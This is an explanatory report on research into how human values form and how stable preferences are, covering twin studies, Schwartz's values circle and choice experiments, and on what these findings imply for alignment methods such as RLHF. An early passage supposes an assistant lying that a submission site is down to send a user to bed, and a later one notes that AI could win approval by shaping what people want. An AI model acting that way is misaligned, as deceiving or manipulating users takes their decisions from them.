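# How human values form, how people weigh their goals, and whether we know enough to align AI with them

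## The question, and what alignment methods assume about human values

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably act as people want, and "human values" is the usual name for what the systems should match. To train a system, engineers have to turn that phrase into something they can write in a document, compute from data or test for. Most current methods start from people's choices, such as which of two answers a rater picks or which action an expert takes. Psychologists, economists, neuroscientists and philosophers were studying how values form, and whether choices reveal them, long before developers trained chatbots. The questions are whether they have learned enough for developers to align AI with human values, and what an AI system with several objectives would have to represent to weigh them as people weigh their goals.

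### One request, several targets

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant at eleven at night to help her finish a ten-page grant application before morning. Earlier in the week, she told it that she has been sleeping badly and wants to protect her health. She will sleep four hours if the assistant helps her finish all ten pages, or seven hours if it helps her cut the application to eight pages.

A value is a lasting, general standard by which a person judges options, and health is one of hers. A goal is an outcome a person is trying to bring about, such as a finished application. Her goals form a goal hierarchy, in which narrower goals serve as means to broader ones. She wants the application for the sake of the grant, and the grant for the sake of her job. If she picks the ten-page plan over the eight-page plan, she expresses a preference, a ranking of one option over another, but the assistant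 cannot tell from that alone which value or goal lay behind it. Volition is forming an intention and starting to act by one's own decision. This is separate from whether her values are served, because an assistant could get her to bed at midnight by pretending that the submission site was down, which would serve her health but take the decision away from her.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose hers is the number of pages plus *w* times the hours of sleep, where *w* is the number of pages an hour of sleep is worth to her. The long plan then scores 10 + 4*w* and the short plan 8 + 7*w*, so she should choose the long plan whenever *w* is below two-thirds. Anyone who writes down this function has to choose a value for *w*, and she may never have chosen one herself.

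In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), of the AI company DeepMind, separated six candidates for what the assistant should serve. An assistant that follows her instructions keeps drafting. Literal obedience has well-known failures. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its written standard for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files. An assistant that follows her intentions would see that she wants an application fit to submit, perhaps a shorter one, although intentions can also rest on bad information. An assistant that follows her revealed preferences, meaning what her behaviour suggests she prefers, would look at how she met earlier deadlines and conclude that she works through the night. Gabriel objects that people often choose what harms them, and that people with few opportunities learn to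 want less. Her informed preferences are what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts, such as how she performs after four hours' sleep, but a fully informed person can still want something destructive. Her interests are what is objectively good for her, and an assistant guided by them might well tell her to stop and sleep.

Gabriel favours the sixth candidate, values, by which he means what the agent morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. This sense is narrower than the one above, since her wish to be healthy would mostly count among her interests. His reason is that moral principles can combine the other candidates, for instance by letting her direct the assistant within limits that protect other people. He also insists that nobody can work out what an AI system ought to do merely by studying what people choose or believe, since people may be mistaken.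 So even a complete science of human values would not settle which values, or whose, a system should follow.

Some developers now write distinctions of this kind into the documents that guide training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks the company's Claude models to attend to a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. In one example, similar to the grant application, a user says that their boss will fire them unless the code gets fixed, and the model might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. The document asks for an appropriate balance among these considerations but gives no figure for *w*. OpenAI is warier of having its models act on a conception of the good. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be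 "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Under both approaches, the trained model does much of the weighing.

### How behaviour becomes a training target

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward function, which assigns higher numbers to better results. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a researcher infers the reward function from a person's behaviour. The researcher records the situations she faced and what she did in each, assumes she was acting more or less competently to collect as much of some reward as she could over time, and searches for a reward function that would make her actions the best or most likely ones. An AI system then learns to maximise that function, or to help her do so. If the grant applicant takes the ten-page plan, the researcher infers that *w* is below two-thirds. A *w* of zero, or even a dislike of sleep,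 fits that single choice equally well, but observing more nights with other deadlines would narrow the range.

"More or less competently" has a standard formula. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe it as the most common model of human choice in machine learning, under the name Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

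The probability that a person makes a choice grows with the exponential of its expected utility, and β sets how consistently she picks the better option. If two options differ in utility by 1, she chooses at random when β is 0, picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1, and picks it 95% of the time when β is 3. The model treats people's mistakes as noise around a utility function that it assumes they have.

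IRL in its basic form needs somebody who can demonstrate the task, and no human can show a many-jointed robot how to move. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked only that people recognise good behaviour when they see it. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and marked which they preferred. A neural network then learned a reward estimate $\hat{r}$ that would predict their answers, on the assumption that

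$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum \hat{r}(\sigma^1)}{\exp \sum \hat{r}(\sigma^1) + \exp \sum \hat{r}(\sigma^2)}$$

where σ¹ and σ² are the clips and each sum runs over the moments of a clip. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with two options and β fixed at 1. Meanwhile the robot or game-player trained to maximise the estimated reward, and its newest attempts supplied the next clips. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which nobody had a good reward function.

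A contractor could mark two clips as equally good, and the network learned from that answer. If she said she couldn't compare them, Christiano and colleagues left her answer out of the data. Leaving it out probably loses little information when the clips show backflips, but when a person's values conflict, as when she weighs sleep against a grant application, "I can't compare these" may be the most informative answer she can give.

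When applied to language models, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which outputs people will prefer. Finally, the language model was trained on some 31,000 further prompts, without further human feedback, to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Each score is a single number, regardless of how the contractors weighed qualities such as accuracy, kindness and brevity.

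The method worked very well by the measure its makers chose, which was mainly contractors' ratings of outputs. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and they even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of the parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But the models were also trained on contractors' ratings, so the main test could hardly expose a gap between what contractors prefer and what people value. Ouyang and colleagues claimed alignment only with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with "human values" in any broader sense.

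GPT-3 is long out of date, but RLHF is still widely used. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, calls it the dominant technical form of alignment. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant, drops the separate reward model but keeps the preference data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it also keeps the assumption that a reward or utility function describes human preferences well. They call the wider outlook "preferentist" and break it into four claims: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences; that a rational agent maximises expected utility; that an AI system serves one person well by satisfying their preferences; and that it serves many people well by satisfying their preferences in aggregate.

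The outlook has mathematical support. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of 1944 shows that a utility function can represent any set of preferences that obeys a few axioms. One axiom, completeness, requires that for every pair of options, a person either prefers one or, having considered both, is indifferent between them. The theorem therefore applies to the grant applicant only if she can already rank every combination of pages and sleep. Experiments are needed to determine whether people can do that.

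### How much of the field shares these assumptions

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) surveyed the literature on value alignment. They gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of four heavily cited papers, including the backflip and InstructGPT papers. They sorted the 576 by number of citations, discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of five co-authors read each paper and scored it on a list of questions drawn from philosophy, sociology and anthropology. Most questions offered two opposed answers and a "not applicable" option.

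| What the paper does | Share of the 94 papers | Agreement between raters | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.54 |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |

Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It tends to be low when nearly every paper gets the same answer, which partly explains the low kappas here. Smart and colleagues put their overall agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen rows of their table average 70%. The figures on preferences, measurability and utility maximisation come from questions on which the raters mostly agreed. The 53% for static values deserves little weight,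 because two raters of the same paper gave the same answer only about half the time. Agreement was also low (54%) on whether a paper recognises one basic value or several.

The sample is also skewed towards preference learning. All four starting papers train models on human preferences, and researchers who cite them are likely to do the same, so the selection method partly explains the high count for preferences and utility maximisation. Smart and colleagues themselves find the utility figure unsurprising for this reason. The sample stops in 2024 and favours papers that had already gathered citations, so it represents the newest work poorly. It reflects the preference-learning tradition up to 2024 better than it reflects alignment research as a whole.

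The finding about missing definitions has some independent support. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers from a separate database search that ran to November 2023. They judged the definitions of value alignment, where there were any, "diverse and often shallow". This verdict is harsher because they had screened for papers that at least attempted a definition. However, they studied definitions of alignment rather than of values, and only one person did the coding.

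A preference-learning researcher might reply that the lack of a definition is deliberate. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks that people can recognise but not specify, and people could use it to teach a backflip without defining one. That is a fair reply for backflips, but it applies to values only if a person who compares two outputs for a few seconds recognises what she values as reliably as she recognises a backflip.

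### Three answers, and three uses for the knowledge

Researchers disagree about whether alignment has to wait for a better account of human values.

One answer is that the science must come first. *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a December 2022 column in Quanta Magazine, argued that human intelligence is bound up with goals and values, so researchers need a scientific theory of intelligence before they can even define the alignment problem. Some alignment researchers similarly call for a theory of how values form.

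Another assumption is that machines can learn values without such a science. Smart and colleagues quote two examples. Leike and colleagues (2018) called their approach agnostic about ethics provided they could supply enough feedback, and Burns and colleagues (2023) wrote "No need to solve human values".

A third answer is that there is no fixed set of values to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people do this partly in conversation with AI systems, which could then win approval by shaping what people want.

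The answers conflict less than they seem to. Burns and colleagues assume only that developers can align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid "egregiously catastrophic outcomes" without first settling the philosophy. Avoiding catastrophe requires a much cruder picture of human values than advising someone does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that preferences are basic, but hold that people build them from their values. *Position* raises a different objection, which better measurement of preferences would not answer. It holds that even coherent preferences often lead societies into dysfunction, and that developers should commit to competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness before they adapt to anybody's preferences.

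How much developers need to know about human values depends on which of three uses they have in mind. To write values down, they need a list whose terms mean much the same to different people, and some account of which value takes priority when two conflict. To infer values from behaviour, they need a dependable link between what people do and what they value, including a good model of people's mistakes. Checking a system that has learned values from data is less demanding because the checker only has to notice when the system goes wrong, but the evidence has to come from somewhere other than the ratings used to train it. This three-part standard is the report's own and does not come from the works cited here.

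A finding can be good enough for one use but not another. Suppose a good survey showed that most people rank health above success at work. A developer could use it to catch a model that never mentions sleep to anyone, but still wouldn't know *w* for the woman with the grant application.

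## Surveys, twin studies and long-term studies of how values form

A developer who wants to write down human values can start from a list that psychologists already use. Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem published a list of ten basic values in 1992, and he and his colleagues later expanded it to nineteen. Much of the research on how values form uses his list and questionnaires, so any flaws in them also affect its results.

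### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations, differ in importance from person to person, and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Earlier psychologists had also drawn up lists of values, but Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, call those lists more or less arbitrary. Schwartz added an account of how values relate to one another, arranging them in a circle where each blends into the next like the colours on a colour wheel. One action can often serve neighbouring values, such as travelling for both pleasure and excitement. Opposite values conflict, so someone who wants excitement usually has to give up some security.

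| Part of the circle | Values in the original ten |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (excitement and novelty) |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism (pleasure for oneself) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards), power (control over people and resources) |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition |
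| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |

Self-transcendence lies opposite self-enhancement, and openness to change lies opposite conservation. To make the list of nineteen values, Schwartz split six of the ten into narrower ones. For instance, he split security into personal and societal security. He also added humility and "face", which means protecting one's public image.

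Shalom Schwartz's first questionnaire asked people to rate 57 abstract values as guiding principles in their lives. Adolescents and people with less schooling had trouble with it, so he wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which doesn't mention values. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two. One security item, for example, describes a person who tries hard to avoid getting sick and thinks staying healthy is very important. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), and researchers infer their values from these ratings. The current version has three items for each of the nineteen values in his theory.

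Some respondents rate nearly everyone as "like me", so researchers often subtract a person's average rating from each of her scores. If the woman with the grant application averages 4.2 over the whole questionnaire and 5.0 on personal security, her centred score for personal security is +0.8. This score measures personal security relative to her other values, not how strongly she holds values in general.

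### How well the circle holds across cultures

Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the current questionnaire on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, in 32 language versions. They used the correlations between values to draw a map that places values close together if the same people tend to rate them highly. When they pooled the groups with equal weight, all nineteen values fell in the predicted order around the circle.

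Schwartz and Cieciuch then compared each group's map with the pooled one. On the axis running from social to personal values, all 49 groups matched it by the usual cutoff. On the axis running from growth to self-protection, 40 groups did, and the maps from Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not. People in only 22 groups separated the self-enhancement values of achievement, control over people and control over resources clearly enough to meet all three statistical criteria. The other groups met them only after the researchers adjusted the model. This part of the model fitted worse in less developed societies (its fit correlated at 0.55 with the Human Development Index). The researchers suggest that people under greater scarcity have less reason to distinguish kinds of self-interest. Less practice with questionnaires might produce the same correlation.

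The questionnaire also failed a test called scalar invariance, which checks whether people who attach equal importance to a value give it equal ratings wherever they live. Without scalar invariance, a higher average for security in one country could reflect how people there tend to answer questionnaires. Researchers can still compare how values correlate with other things across countries, though they need some caution with self-enhancement. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes the same problem with the 21-item version used in the European Social Survey, which separates only seven values.

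Schwartz devised both the theory and the questionnaire, so tests by other teams are useful. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the current questionnaire to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 and found that it consistently measured the nineteen values and their four broad groups.

Schwartz's list provides a usable vocabulary for writing values down, at least at the level of its four broad groups of values, which the questionnaire measured reliably in all 49 cultural groups. The list is much less useful for describing how people prioritize values. Benevolence ranks near the top on average and power at the bottom, but this average order is not the same as a typical person's. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) cites research in which up to 53% of people had no single dominant value.

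The grant applicant's choice is also hard to assess with the questionnaire. Her health falls mainly under personal security and her success at work under achievement. In the median group, personal security scored slightly higher than achievement (centred scores of 0.28 and 0.08), but these are two of the least reliable of the nineteen scales. Personal security met even a lenient standard of reliability in only 16 of the 49 groups, and achievement in 27.

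### Genes, parents and everything else

Children's values resemble their parents' only slightly. *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath, 2016) surveyed 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, and most of their parents, using a shortened questionnaire. Correlations between a parent's and a child's ratings of the same value ranged from −0.01 to 0.24 and averaged about 0.12.

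Even that resemblance could come from upbringing or from genes, and twins help to separate the two. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins share their home to the same degree, a simple calculation divides the differences between people into three parts:

$$a^2 = 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ}), \qquad c^2 = 2r_{DZ} - r_{MZ}, \qquad e^2 = 1 - r_{MZ}$$

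Here $r_{MZ}$ and $r_{DZ}$ are the correlations between identical and between fraternal twins, $a^2$ is the genetic share (heritability), $c^2$ is the share due to surroundings that make twins alike, and $e^2$ is everything else, including measurement error. For conformity, Kandler and colleagues found correlations of 0.39 for identical twins and 0.21 for same-sex fraternal twins, which give $a^2$ = 36%, $c^2$ = 3% and $e^2$ = 61%.

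Kandler and colleagues used a fuller model, which brings in opposite-sex twins and the parents, and allows for the tendency of couples to hold similar values. For conformity it gives 27%, 11% and 62%, so the genetic share depends a good deal on the model. Its results for all eight values were:

| Value | Genes | Parents' values, passed on through the environment | Other surroundings that twins share | Everything else, including measurement error |
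|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 47% | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Benevolence | 40% | 1% | 0% | 57% |
| Self-direction | 39% | 1% | 0% | 56% |
| Conformity | 27% | 0% | 11% | 62% |
| Stimulation | 23% | 0% | 9% | 68% |
| Power | 21% | 3% | 13% | 58% |
| Hedonism | 12% | 0% | 13% | 75% |
| Security | 0% | 4% | 11% | 85% |

Some rows add up to less than 100% because parents who pass on genes for a value may also provide a home that encourages it, and the model counts this overlap separately. Correcting for unreliable measurement raises the average genetic share from 26% to 37% and lowers the average in the last column from 65% to 50%.

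Parents may influence values in ways this design can't detect. If all parents persuade their children that kindness matters more than power, they raise everyone's score for kindness without creating differences for a twin study to explain. Parents and children in this sample did both rank benevolence near the top and power at the bottom. Two siblings can also react differently to the same parent, and the model then counts the parent's influence under "everything else". The genetic share also includes some social influence, because a child's inherited temperament affects how other people treat her. To keep the questionnaire short, Kandler and colleagues dropped the items on tradition, where upbringing may matter most. An earlier twin study of religious values found that shared surroundings explained 44% of the differences in adolescence and 37% in young adulthood.

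Other twin studies also find that genes contribute to values, but their estimates of how much vary widely. *Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values and found statistically significant heritability estimates from 24.5% to 85.7%, with generally weaker effects of the shared environment. The heritability range leaves out many of the small estimates because it covers only statistically significant ones.

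Estimates of how much genes and environment contribute to individual values are unsettled, as the findings on achievement show. *Phenotypic, genetic, and environmental properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire*, a study of 695 Australian twins, found that environment best explained differences in how much people valued achievement. It also cites a study of twins raised apart that estimated the heritability of achievement as a work value at 56%. The two studies used different questionnaires, and their samples were too small for precise estimates.

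The evidence on openness to change is similarly unsettled. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, studied 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins. Each child sorted twenty cartoons of a character doing things such as helping others, and could call only two "very important". Genes explained 47% of the differences in self-enhancement, 31% in conservation and 29% in self-transcendence, but none in openness to change. Among the slightly older German twins, genes explained 41% of the differences on the dimension that runs from openness to conservation. Genetic influence on openness may appear later in childhood. The different results could also come from the measures or from the samples, since only 62 of the Israeli pairs were identical twins.

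In all these studies, about half or more of the differences in most values fall in the last column, which covers influences that siblings don't share and measurement error. Kandler and colleagues suggest separate friends and individual experiences as possible influences, but twin correlations can't show which experiences matter or how they affect values.

### Culture, religion and generation

Religion and schooling are correlated with values in many countries. Uzefovsky and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 15 countries in which religious Christians, Jews and Muslims put more weight on conservation and less on openness than less religious people did. In a survey of more than 26,000 people in 20 European countries, more educated people put more weight on openness and self-transcendence.

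These correlations don't show whether religion changes people's values or attracts people who already hold them. In the Israeli study, religious upbringing was related to children's values much as religiosity is related to adults' values. Seven-year-olds don't usually choose their religion, so adults choosing a religion that suits them can't be the whole explanation. But the children share genes with the parents who chose their religion, so the link may not be due entirely to upbringing.

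Differences between the sexes are consistent but small. In the families Kandler and colleagues studied, females rated benevolence higher (a correlation with sex of about 0.25), and males rated power higher (0.13 among children and 0.28 among parents). An assistant could infer very little about a user's values from the user's sex.

Values also differ between generations. *Constructive Alignment* summarises the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's argument that people's core values reflect the conditions of their early lives, so a society's values shift as younger generations replace older ones. To test this, researchers have to separate the effects of generation and age. A single survey can't do that, because a 70-year-old and a 30-year-old differ in both. In the German twin study, children scored about 0.8 on hedonism and their parents about −0.2, but researchers can't tell from these scores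 alone whether the children will value hedonism less as they age.

### How values change with age

Researchers who follow the same people over time measure two kinds of stability. Rank-order stability is high when people who rate achievement above their peers at 15 still do so at 25. Mean-level stability is high when the group's average rating stays about the same. The average can change without affecting anyone's rank, for example if everyone's rating of achievement falls by one point. Ranks can also change while the average stays the same, if half the group's ratings rise and the other half's fall by the same amount.

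Values are least stable early in life. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, a study of two German panels, cites work showing that values change within a few months to two years in childhood and early youth. They continue to change at a low to moderate pace through adolescence and young adulthood. Conservation values may be steadier in the teens than in the twenties.

*Human Values Across the Lifespan* describes a rough pattern in how people's values change, on average, with age. Adolescents become more concerned with themselves and with growth, so self-enhancement and openness rise while self-transcendence and conservation stay flat or fall. In adulthood, self-enhancement and openness fall while self-transcendence and conservation rise.

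The evidence on adults is thin. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* lists only a few studies that followed adults over time, most of them for three years or less and many with convenience samples. The exceptions are German panels covering 18 and 26 years and a Dutch panel covering 12 years.

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* gives Schwartz's three likely causes of value change in adults: events that affect a whole society, such as war or economic crisis; physical decline; and life events, such as leaving school, marrying or having a child. Migration and a first job would belong with the life events. To measure their effect, researchers need ratings of people's values from before and after the event, and ratings from similar people who did not experience it. The comparison is needed because people who emigrate, for example,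 may have valued stimulation more than their neighbours did even before they left.

*A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports that the values people rate as highly important are much more stable over time than their less important ones. Personality traits, such as open-mindedness, show no such pattern. If this holds up, an assistant that remembers what a user cares about could rely on her most important values for longer than on the rest.

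*Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) reports that among children and adolescents in several cultures, incoherence among a person's values came before change in those values. If so, a young user's contradictory answers may be a sign of change and not just noise. *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (2024), a twin study in a neighbouring field, traced change in social ideology to the shared environment alone. The child studies found only small effects of the shared environment, but it may explain more about how people's views change than about how they differ at one moment.

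### From outside pressure to endorsed value

A child may finish her homework because her parents reward her, and years later work hard because she believes in it. Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, calls this process internalisation and describes degrees of it. At first, she works only to gain rewards or avoid punishment. Then she pressures herself to work, to avoid guilt or shame. Later, she accepts the reason for working hard, and in the fullest form of internalisation she reconciles hard work with her other values, so that it feels like her own choice. The theory predicts that people internalise a value more fully when others explain it, leave them some choice, help them feel capable and treat them warmly.

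Studies of families provide only indirect evidence on this. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite a large study of adolescents whose own values were correlated with the values they said their parents emphasised. The adolescents reported both sets of values, so some may have read their own values into their parents. Kandler and colleagues cite a finding that parents distinguish the values they hold from those they want their children to adopt. Comparing parents' ratings of their own values with their children's, as Kandler and colleagues do, will therefore miss some of what parents try to teach. Neither result shows a child moving from holding a value under pressure to endorsing it. To observe that, researchers would have to ask the same child repeatedly why she holds a value, as well as how strongly she holds it.

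The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures what people value, but not why they value it. Suppose two applicants both say that an ambitious person is "very much like me". One loves her research, and the other couldn't face her father if she failed. They would get the same achievement score and might both work until three in the morning, but an AI assistant that respects volition should perhaps treat them differently. It might help the first applicant finish and ask the second whether she wants to go on.

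### From stated values to behaviour

Values affect behaviour indirectly, by influencing what people notice and how they feel about it. Yehudai and colleagues summarise research in which people who rate self-transcendence highly pay more attention to chances to help others. Behaviour also affects values, because people choose situations that suit their values, and acting in those situations strengthens those values. Somebody who takes a sales job for the money may come to care more about achievement after a few years of sales targets. Correlations can't show whether their colleagues' example, their own reasoning or the brain's learning from reward produced the change.

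When inferring values from behaviour, the strength of the link matters more than whether one exists. If a value correlated at 0.3 with a behaviour, it would account for 9% of the variance between people in that behaviour. Even a correlation of 0.5 would leave 75% to habit, money, other people and other factors. The strength varies with the value, the behaviour and the method, so no single figure applies. Some researchers ask people how often they do things that express a value, which means both measures come from the same person. A charity game in which players give up money is a better test, but it covers only a small part of life. Without a reliable figure for the behaviour in question, a developer can't say how much a user's late nights, for example, reveal about her values.

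The questionnaires look more useful for checking a trained system, since a checker could ask whether a model that advises people neglects a whole region of the circle. Human-like answers from a model that takes the questionnaire itself would not prove that it has human values, because Yehudai and colleagues got a human-like circle from seven language models just by prompting them to imagine being a person who values, for example, power or tradition.

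### Why importance ratings don't give exchange rates

Suppose the grant applicant rates personal security at 5 and achievement at 4. With those ratings, she might give up an hour's sleep for a quarter of a page, or she might refuse to give it up for fewer than three pages. The questionnaire can't distinguish these cases because it has no questions about pages or hours. It also can't show that her fourth hour of sleep is worth more to her than her eighth. Forcing people to rank their values doesn't solve the problem. The Israeli children could call only two cartoons "very important", which gives a better order of priority but not the rate at which a child would trade one value for another.

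The questionnaires measure values one at a time, not how people trade one against another. This is a serious gap because, in Schwartz's own theory, values affect behaviour through those trade-offs. To estimate *w*, a researcher would have to offer the applicant different combinations of sleep and pages and observe which she chooses.

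## Choice experiments: whether people have settled preferences to find

Offering the grant applicant different plans can reveal her *w* only if she has one that stays roughly the same across questions and ways of asking them. Many people's preferences are not that stable, at least for gambles.

### Two bets and two ways of asking

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports experiments in which 261 male undergraduates considered pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. Each pair had a P bet, with a high probability of a modest win, and a $ bet, with a lower probability of a large win. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later named a price for each bet on its own. Someone who prefers the P bet should put the higher price on it, but participants who had chosen the P bet often put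 the higher price on the $ bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one college student about a reversal of this kind. He had faced the same pair of bets three times in each task:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Average payoff | Times chosen | Bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A ($ bet) | 11 in 36 | 1,600 points | 150 points | 385 points | 0 of 3 | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B (P bet) | 35 in 36 | 400 points | 100 points | 386 points | 3 of 3 | 400, 400, 400 |

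No utility function fits both his bids and his choices. In his third round of bids, he valued Bet A at 550 points and Bet B at 400, yet he always chose Bet B over Bet A. If he traded on these answers, somebody could sell him Bet A for 550 points, let him swap it for Bet B, and buy Bet B back for 400, leaving him with no bet and 150 fewer points.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two. To price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the odds and the possible loss. The starting number pulls the final answer towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A choice between two bets has no such starting number, so the amount to win matters less. The student's bids fit this account. He bid 400 points for Bet B, the most it could pay, so he had not adjusted at all. For Bet A, he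 came down from 1,600 by about a thousand points, but his bid was still at least 115 points above the average payoff.

One student picked for an interview proves little about people in general, but his answers show that a reversal needn't come from carelessness. He contradicted himself in the same way each time, and when Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said he was. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, reported a replication in Las Vegas, so the effect isn't confined to student laboratories. They did not think anyone had to call the behaviour irrational, but it undermines the idea that expected utility describes how people make risky decisions.

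The wording of a question can matter as well as its type. *Constructive Alignment* cites a finding by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people favour a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its mortality rate, although the probabilities are the same.

An assistant trying to learn *w* could have the same problem. It could ask the applicant to choose between the ten-page and eight-page plans, or ask how many pages an hour of sleep is worth to her. The second question makes her answer in pages, so she might start from the ten pages she had planned and adjust too little. Nobody has tested this with grant applications, but the results with bets give a reason to expect the two questions to produce different values of *w*.

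### Defending a choice that one did not make

People also fail to notice when someone else has changed their answer. In the first experiment on choice blindness, by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. On 3 of 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to detect 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment ended. Some people justified their choice with features that only the swapped-in face had.

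Choices between faces are a weak test of values, because it matters little which of two strangers looks better. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested moral opinions instead. Participants filled in a paper survey on moral principles and on dilemmas then in the news. A magic trick built into the survey reversed two of their answers, and the experimenters then asked them to explain their views. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

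The 69% figure is the share of participants who missed at least one of the two reversals, while the other 31% caught both. Hall and colleagues report that most reversals went unnoticed, so the share of reversals missed is between half and 69%. Some participants may have assumed that they had misread the form the first time, or may have been too polite to object. Even so, a person who argues fluently for a view may be giving reasons that had nothing to do with how she came to it. An AI developer who asks raters to explain their choices therefore can't assume that the explanations describe what produced those choices.

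Choosing can also change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* summarises research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it. This happened most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

In these experiments, a change in someone's ratings after a choice doesn't prove that her preferences changed. Suppose she rates trips to Lisbon and Rome at 6 out of 10 each, chooses Lisbon, and later rates Lisbon at 7 and Rome at 5. She may have changed her mind, or she may have liked Lisbon slightly better all along and her first ratings were too coarse to show it. Card tricks avoid this problem because the experimenter decides which option the participant ends up with. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe findings that people's liking for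 an option they had rejected increased seconds after the experimenter passed it off as their choice. A hidden preference for that option can't easily explain the change, since they had just turned it down. Taya and colleagues add that researchers have replicated choice blindness in various domains.

### The same dilemma on another day

People sometimes give different answers to the same moral question, even when no one tricks them. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, each description gave the years of life the patient would gain, number of elderly dependants, years spent waiting, expected working hours and level of obesity. Participants answered 60 questions per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions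 appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

For each repeated question, the researchers calculated how often a person chose the patient they favored overall. The 52 participants averaged over 99% on three easy questions and 86% to 88% on three questions that divided people. This measure slightly overstates consistency, because someone who answered a question twenty times by tossing a coin would score about 59%. Only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer.

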